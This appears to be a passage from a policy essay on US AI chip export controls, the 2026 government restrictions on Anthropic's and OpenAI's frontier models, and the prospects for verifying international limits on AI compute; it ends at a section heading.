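The buyer can also refuse to depend on the seller. Soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. If such pressure works, the United States gets neither the revenue nor the leverage, though it also avoids the harm the sales would have done.

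Even in wartime, a government can reasonably sell an enemy goods that take longer to turn into military strength than it expects the war to last, or goods whose revenue it badly needs. Britain traded with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the end of the First World War, according to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*. At the start of the war it had restricted only a fifth of the goods it eventually banned. A government that expects any conflict with China to be many years away could similarly justify selling it chips that will soon be out of date. The sale would be harder to justify if the chips helped train models that were useful in developing later models.

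### What controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on R comes from an earlier set of controls. The American government keeps lists of foreign organisations to which American firms can't freely sell. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American suppliers when the government added their Chinese customers to these lists.

The sample covered 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what the wider market would predict. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

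For the longer-term effects, the study compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. A control on one buyer can therefore reduce a supplier's revenue by more than the value of its sales to that buyer.

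The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their existing suppliers from other countries earned more. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, which Chinese firms turned to for several years before the Dutch government restricted its exports too. This supports the claim that refusing a sale raises a, although a new Chinese supplier may not be as good as the American one it replaces.

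The study is less helpful on whether lost sales reduce research. Affected firms did not significantly cut capital spending, on things like buildings and equipment, but research spending is different. The costs it found may also be higher than those for AI chips in 2026. Most of the listings came before the AI boom, when suppliers had trouble finding other buyers. A company with a long queue of customers can replace a lost one more easily. A fall in a company's share price is also a cost to its owners, which a government may accept for the sake of security.

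In *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Long (2025) argues that controls hurt research by reducing chipmakers' revenue. He estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if all semiconductor trade with China stopped, a hypothetical scenario much broader than any actual control. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, but firms in mainland China would gain only $9 billion. On these figures, most of China's initial alternatives would come from American allies and partners, who could agree to withhold them as well.

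### Taxing exports in place of banning them

In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) ask how heavily a government should tax exports of goods that a rival's armed forces can use. Their example is an American chip sold to China. Of each dollar of sales, roughly 20 cents' worth goes to the Chinese military, while 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside electronics that Americans buy. A tax raises the price of chips for the Chinese military, but also the price of those electronics for Americans. The best tax is higher when military tension is high, and lower when China can easily replace American chips with its own. If a government can only ban exports of a good or leave them unrestricted, a complete ban can be the best choice.

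The 25 percent payment on H200 sales only loosely resembles the tax in the model, which discourages sales in proportion to the harm they do. A payment negotiated case by case gives the government a reason to approve more sales, and Nvidia could absorb the cost without raising its price in China.

Alekseev and Lin's data show how much governments' concern about security changes over time. In 1990, countries on the same side of the Cold War traded dual-use goods with one another as though that trade received a 40 percent subsidy. The effect had disappeared by 2019, and the war in Ukraine then reversed about half of the decline since the mid-1990s. The number of product categories that the European Union flags as dual-use rose from about 600 to 1,200 over a similar period. A government can stop exporting a good it used to sell because relations between countries have changed, even if the good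 has not.

To estimate the stakes, they fitted their model to a possible conflict between the United States and China. They inferred from American military spending in 2018 that the United States values its chance of winning at 2.5 times its annual output. This estimate depends heavily on including both countries' and their allies' existing weapons, as well as the allies' spending. Without these, it falls to 36 percent of annual output.

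Export policy has modest effects in the model. Acting alone, the United States improves its military position relative to China by 1.7 percent, while China can improve its own by 2.1 percent. When American allies join in, the American effect grows to about three times China's. Smuggling through third countries more than halves the effects. Supporting defence production at home has about five times the effect of trade policy. Given these results, a government has strong reasons to persuade its allies to join and to enforce its existing controls.

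Alekseev and Lin's model probably understates the importance of AI chips because it measures how much the military buys of each good, directly or through its suppliers. They acknowledge that Nvidia's chips may be a bottleneck for innovation even if they are not one for weapons production.

### Smuggling and rented chips

A smuggler can buy servers through a company in a country that faces looser controls and send them on to China. Chinese developers can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad, so the chips never enter China. In both cases the American chipmaker still earns revenue from the first sale.

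Smuggling raises a, but it is a poor reason to sell openly. Suppose a is 0.6 only because of smuggling, and good enforcement could lower it to 0.2. The third case in the first table then becomes the second, and the state should refuse the sale and spend money on enforcement, as long as enforcement costs less than the harm it prevents. An alternative that China makes for itself is different, because American customs enforcement cannot stop it.

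By November 2026 the American government was moving towards stricter enforcement. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule of 16 November on sales to data centres abroad, which is officially meant to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Chipmakers and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because Lutnick judged that buyers there were unusually likely to divert them.

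The rule came during the week of President Trump's planned visit to China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate such exports. Yet licensing H200 sales to China while making smuggling harder has some logic. When the government licenses a sale, it receives a payment, learns who the buyer is and can refuse later sales. Smuggled chips strengthen the rival without any of these benefits, and they may be newer models that the government would never have licensed.

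Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. The senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

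Senators from both parties treated revenue as a weak excuse. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "profit will never come before patriotism". Scott also complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering the country to increase Nvidia's profits, and asked why the government had let him. The committee wants Lutnick to answer for the government's part, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

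## When do governments and firms agree to withhold, and when do they clash?

A firm may want to sell a technology or withhold it, and its government may want either as well, which gives four combinations. American AI companies and their government went through all four between February and July 2026.

| Combination | Example | Who could not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | Anthropic's best models and China | Users in China and other rival countries |
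| The firm sells, the government forbids | Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice |
| The firm withholds, the government wants access | Claude and the Pentagon, from February | Nobody at first, but Anthropic refused two kinds of use |
| Both sell | GPT-5.6, from 9 July | All but about 20 companies until 9 July; the public has had access since |

In the China case, the government didn't have to order Anthropic to withhold its best models. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries away from them before the government acted in June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

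The Pentagon wanted broader use of Claude than Anthropic would allow. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked AI suppliers to allow use of their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When it refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in government work. Anthropic is challenging that label in court.

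The government wanted to use Claude on wider terms but ended up giving it up. It could do without Claude because it had another supplier. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It offered Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected. Two days later Amazon reported to officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Amazon is a major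 investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says it was told on a 1 p.m. call to take both versions down within 90 minutes, with no explanation of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic published these terms that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

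Anthropic then cut off all its customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but older Claude models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, who had recently left as the administration's AI czar, wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also cites a person briefed on the conversations, who said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. In October the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, repeated the government's version and said the controls followed within two hours of the refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls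 can keep AI labs in line*).

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic had defended the limited release of Mythos Preview in April on much the same grounds, saying that defenders needed a head start. By June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough for a public release, but the government disagreed.

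### Could foreigners get the same abilities elsewhere?

More than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government on 14 June to lift the directive. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes their letter, which called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Many signatories regularly used other models for the same work. The signatories also thought Chinese models were only months behind, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes their complaint that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders".

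In terms of the rule for refusing a sale, the signatories were arguing that *a*, the share of the benefit that a buyer can get elsewhere, was high, which would mean that the order prevented little harm. Anthropic's tests supported them, showing that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that no other model reached the bar that Mythos had set.

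Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Other models could do the work in Amazon's report, but none matched the full ability behind Fable's safeguards. The important disagreement was over how likely an attacker was to get from the work in the report to that full ability, and the government has not published its estimate.

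Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that kind of evidence on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether models still on sale had the same capability, who had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed over 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries, and its foreign partners were still waiting for access at the end of June.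 Even when the company and the government both wanted to restrict a model, they disagreed about whom to trust with it.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter, at the price of blocking more harmless requests from programmers. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards
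- to report serious misuse and weaknesses quickly
- to provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common security standard for the industry

It isn't clear which of these the government insisted on. Lutnick had already cited a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" when he allowed the partial return. He later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire.

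Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and investors would worry about a product that the government might switch off at any time. The need for investors' money pushes a firm to sell its technology, but it also made this firm easier for the government to restrain.

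### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

OpenAI negotiated before launching GPT-5.6. In late June the White House asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the American government had never asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The company said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default", but complied because it thought cooperation was the best route to a wide release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back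 and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in an interview covered by Fortune (2026). The government gave its approval on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

OpenAI therefore had 13 days of limited sales, while Anthropic's best public model was offline for 18 days, a difference that any company planning a launch would consider.

Both companies were dealing with a process that President Trump had just begun to set up. In an order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), he told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Models would count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers of such models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.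 Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary programme is mandatory in all but name, because companies have seen what happens to those that refuse a request. In *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation likewise said the order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

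Officials' statements support this reading. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). In October, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) took the disclaimer more seriously, praising the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, though it warned that the reviews might become a gate that favoured established companies. But it was published on 2 June, ten days before the directive. An essay in Lawfare reconciles the disclaimer with the pressure by arguing that the pressure comes from government contracts. A company that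 wants to sell to the government has to meet its expectations, even if no statute requires a licence.

Much depends on whether the threat of export controls would survive in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive answers and never see the weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply would be the risk of distillation, in which someone uses the model's answers to train another model. Yet the rules on releases to foreigners exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it. The legal puzzle arises because Lutnick applied export law, which deals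 with copies and know-how, to a level of access that provides only a service.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive on 23 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the legal ground shaky and wants Congress to create an agency to review AI security and give it clear emergency powers. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law that applies equally to every leading developer.

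A licence normally comes with a published rule on who must apply and what standard they must meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but both companies waited for the government's approval before releasing their best models to the public in July. Calling that a de facto licence seems fair for those two releases. The practice would be less certain to hold against a company with no government contracts, no upcoming share sale and a willingness to go to court.

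### Inferring a motive from who is shut out

Whom a restriction excludes is a clue to its purpose. A firm protecting its profits would likely shut out competitors at home and abroad and sell to everyone else. A firm or government worried about security would likely exclude people because of their nationality or because it doesn't trust them, whether or not they are competitors. If the reason is a shortage of chips, the seller would likely raise prices or make customers wait, whoever they are.

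China is a hard case for this test because the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic most wants to keep out are competitors as well as foreign and distrusted. The motives are easier to separate for customers who fall into only one of those groups. Anthropic's regional ban excludes even a Chinese hospital, which is not a competitor, and its terms of service forbid even an American AI laboratory to use Claude to build a competing model. Anthropic therefore seems to have both motives, with distrust behind the regional ban and competition behind the terms of service.

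Project Glasswing is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, since Anthropic gave Mythos to Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. But both also sell Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic had reason to treat them as partners.

The June directive excluded people by nationality, as one would expect if the motive was security. Lutnick could argue that a user in a friendly country might pass access on to a hostile one, and his department did consider such "diversion risks". Even so, the directive was oddly broad. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, remarked that the same government wanted to export advanced chips to China and to stop Britain from using American models.

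The law that Lutnick used better explains the pattern. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone. But export controls apply only to foreigners, so a government that relies on them has to exclude people by nationality, whatever its motive. The test fails here because the law determined who was excluded.

The test also doesn't account for the possibility that a government restricts a firm to punish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The directive did not cover GPT-5.5, although that model also had strong cyber abilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a British government evaluation in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a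 company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed the same attack more often. The commentary argues that the order gave OpenAI an advantage. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against simple revenge, since OpenAI then had to wait as well, although it received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

The GPT-5.6 release restricted access in two ways. The government approved the early customers, which is consistent with a concern about their trustworthiness. OpenAI did not name them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders can't check whether the list excluded OpenAI's competitors. In the same announcement, OpenAI limited an unusually fast version of the model to select customers "as we expand capacity", as quoted on Hacker News' *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. One would expect such a waiting list when chips are scarce.

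When Fable returned, many subscribers could at first use it within their weekly allowance, but Anthropic announced that they would have to pay for it with credits after 7 July, and later moved the date to 12 July. Anthropic gave no reason for the charge, which could reflect a shortage of chips or a wish for more revenue.

The test doesn't apply well to the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic objected to particular uses and was willing to keep the customer. It gave up revenue, so immediate profit can't have been the motive. Sacks has accused the company of using fear of AI to win regulation that suits it, which would make safety a pretext for commercial gain. Looking at whom a company excludes can't settle that charge, because a company using security as a pretext would choose restrictions that look motivated by security.

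Each side's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic lost government business and had to fight the supply-chain label, so its stance was probably not just a pose, although a reputation for restraint may attract other customers. The government accepted its own agencies losing Mythos for two weeks, which suggests that at least some officials were seriously worried.

Another clue to the motive for a restriction is whether it ends when the stated reason no longer applies. The controls on Fable ended after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, as we would expect if the motive was security. But by then the government had also obtained promises of early access, staff and computing power, which it might have wanted anyway.

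### Bargaining with an owner

In June 2026 the American government was asking AI developers for up to 30 days of access to their models and promising to protect their intellectual property in return. It never had to bargain like this over nuclear warheads, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ruled out private owners. The government could withhold a bomb without persuading a seller, and no customer sued when supply stopped.

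The government also wanted to use the model it was restricting. Federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5, because its ability to find flaws, which makes it dangerous, also helps defend government networks. By contrast, the United States can keep nuclear warheads from other countries without depriving its own armed forces of them.

Private ownership weakened the June restriction. Anthropic, its customers, security experts and members of both parties pressed the government to lift or justify it, and it lasted 18 days. The limits on Chinese access, which the firm and the government both want, have had no comparable opposition within the United States. According to the withholding thesis, commercial and security motives together make a restriction tighter. That seems to hold when the firm and the government want to exclude the same people. But when the firm wants to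 sell to people the government wants to exclude, commercial value gives it a reason to oppose the restriction and the money to do so.

A private owner can restrict a technology before the state does. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April, eight weeks before the President signed an order on such models.

The nearest nuclear parallel is the reactor trade of the 1970s, when the United States had to persuade France and West Germany to give up orders for sensitive plants. Those sellers were backed by their own governments, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to American law. Congress could give the executive a clear power to block their models, but the companies already have hundreds of millions of users, whereas in 1946 Congress legislated before there was a commercial nuclear industry.

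## Why is it harder for rivals to agree on limits when a technology earns money?

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven, because its instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about other things, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

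Rivals struggled to agree on inspections even for nuclear weapons, which are not sold commercially. If a technology also earns money, a limit can cost a country income, and inspectors may see commercial secrets as well as military ones. In June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Some analysts oppose such an agreement, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

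### Detection and disclosure

An inspection that reveals cheating can also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use this trade-off to explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. A simple way to write their argument is to call the access that inspectors need *N* and the most access that the inspected state will tolerate *T*. A verified agreement is possible only if

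*N ≤ T*

In 1963, counted in inspections per year, *N* was 7 for the United States and *T* was 3 for the Soviet Union.

*N* depends on distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The uses are easier to tell apart when they differ in appearance, manufacture or deployment, and when converting the technology from civilian to military use is slow. When the two look alike, inspectors need closer access.

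*T* depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Suppose two countries ban armed drones. To check the ban, inspectors may have to visit factories that make civilian drones. They could learn there how a company builds its power systems and how many military drones the country could produce in a war. Inspectors can learn more from such a visit when the technology has more uses.

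If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, *N* is high and *T* is low. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
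| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with close inspection or a narrow scope |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

### Missiles, satellites and reactors

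Missiles became easier to limit as they grew less like civilian rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The United States therefore asked for inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

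Satellite technology became harder to limit as it developed. Early satellites did so little that American intelligence could tell what each was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The armed forces and private companies had also both come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

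This comparison is persuasive because the political conditions were much the same for missiles and satellites. The superpowers signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their satellite talks were making no progress. In 1987 they accepted highly intrusive inspections of medium-range missiles, and then again failed to reach an agreement on satellites.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since one enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because these would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

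### Is the money itself the obstacle?

A large civilian market does not rule out an agreement. Merchant shipping was a huge business in 1922, when the naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections. Heavy guns and armour were easy to recognise, so checking compliance did not require boarding cargo ships.

Chemicals are a harder test, because ordinary factories can make ingredients for weapons and almost every industry uses their products. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to the minor role chemical weapons play in most armed forces.

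Their treatment of biology is less convincing. They describe biological weapons much as they describe chemical ones, as niche weapons related to a very large civilian industry, yet they put modern biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. Those ratings match what happened, since the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. But they knew the outcomes when they made the ratings, and with only five cases in the dead zone, moving one affects the result. Still, Daley adds that talks on biological inspections failed partly over commercial confidentiality.

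Commercial value seems to hinder agreement on limits most when the product a company sells is also what a rival fears. A government then can't ban the product without losing the income, or open it to inspectors without exposing trade secrets.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the signs of a military purpose would lie deep inside the software and AI will have so many uses. This is a prediction, since their dataset does not include AI. The dataset also leaves out chips, which are components rather than weapons. In an appendix, they rate semiconductors as hard to distinguish and widely used, but they caution against counting the lack of chip treaties as support for their theory, since states have had little reason to want such treaties.

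Military and civilian AI are easier to tell apart at some stages than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, training data as hard, and computing power as slightly easier. Military hardware is the easiest, so a rival can recognise an armed drone as military more easily than the model that steers it.

Being able to distinguish military from civilian uses also matters less if a rule covers both. If two countries capped the size of all training runs, inspectors would not have to work out what each model was for. But the cap would also restrict the products that companies sell, so the commercial cost would be much higher. American planners rejected a ban on atomic energy in 1946 for a similar reason, even though its commercial value was still only a hope.

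Daley considers a less demanding bargain, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance but accepts no cap. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing. The leader would refuse if it expected a small lead to turn into a lasting advantage, because it would then gain more from secrecy.

### Chips as the new uranium

An agreement could also cover the chips that AI needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. To show how much chips matter, it cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to create a model and the model's scores on standard tests.

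Under their plan, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres to count the chips, cameras that reveal tampering would monitor them, and inspectors would confirm the destruction of old chips. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone took it to the wrong country.

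The plan is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, not at China. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its own chips because losing them would endanger everyone, which is also why the United States wanted Russia to secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse. Between the great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage because they expect each side to break an unverified treaty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that this threat differs from nuclear deterrence because the rival acts before the dangerous project succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. The rival therefore has to see the project in time, so visibility matters even without a treaty.

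Horowitz and Kahn make the main objection in an AI Frontiers commentary, where they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input. They expect Chinese companies, which have strong economic incentives, to learn to make advanced chips eventually. They also suggest that freely available models may become good enough for most business and military work, which would reduce states' need for the best chips.

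For now, the chip supply looks like more of a bottleneck than this objection implies. It depends on TSMC and ASML, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They think supply will probably stay this concentrated for the next few years.

The nuclear suppliers did not fully meet the commentary's condition either. Pakistan and Brazil built their own centrifuges after suppliers had become more careful. A cartel can still be useful if making a substitute takes a long time.

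The comparison with uranium is also weaker because states would have to keep tightening a limit on chips as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb hardly changes from year to year.

### Can inspectors find the computers?

The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres is roughly true of large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cooling equipment for that many chips looks odd on the small building that houses them. Cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

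Their evidence for the limit is one program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make the task harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

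Sales records help with the sites that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

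Whether that is good enough depends on the limit the states agree on. Four proposed treaties would forbid training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an illustrative figure for an H100.

| Limit on operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
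| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Anyone trying to break the highest limit quickly would need a computing site so large that it would be difficult to hide, but they could break the lowest limit in a month with a site that satellites would probably miss. Monitoring large computing sites can therefore support a loose limit now, but not the stricter limits that better algorithms may make necessary.

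### Can inspectors check what the computers do?

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it is running without seeing the company's models or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
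- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could fairly soon start on the methods that rely on people, though nobody knows how well these would work. A determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Commercial value gives companies a reason to want those problems solved. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could check how foreign customers use its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Chipmakers would then earn more, whereas nuclear inspections never opened new markets for warhead makers.

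Better technology can make agreement harder as well as easier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a site and report only whether the site complied. That would raise *T*, the access a state tolerates, because no person would see the secrets. But Daley warns that AI is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A list of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A state that fears this will share less, which will make its rival more suspicious. The rival will then ask for more access, widening the gap between *N* and *T*.

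### A cartel of states and companies

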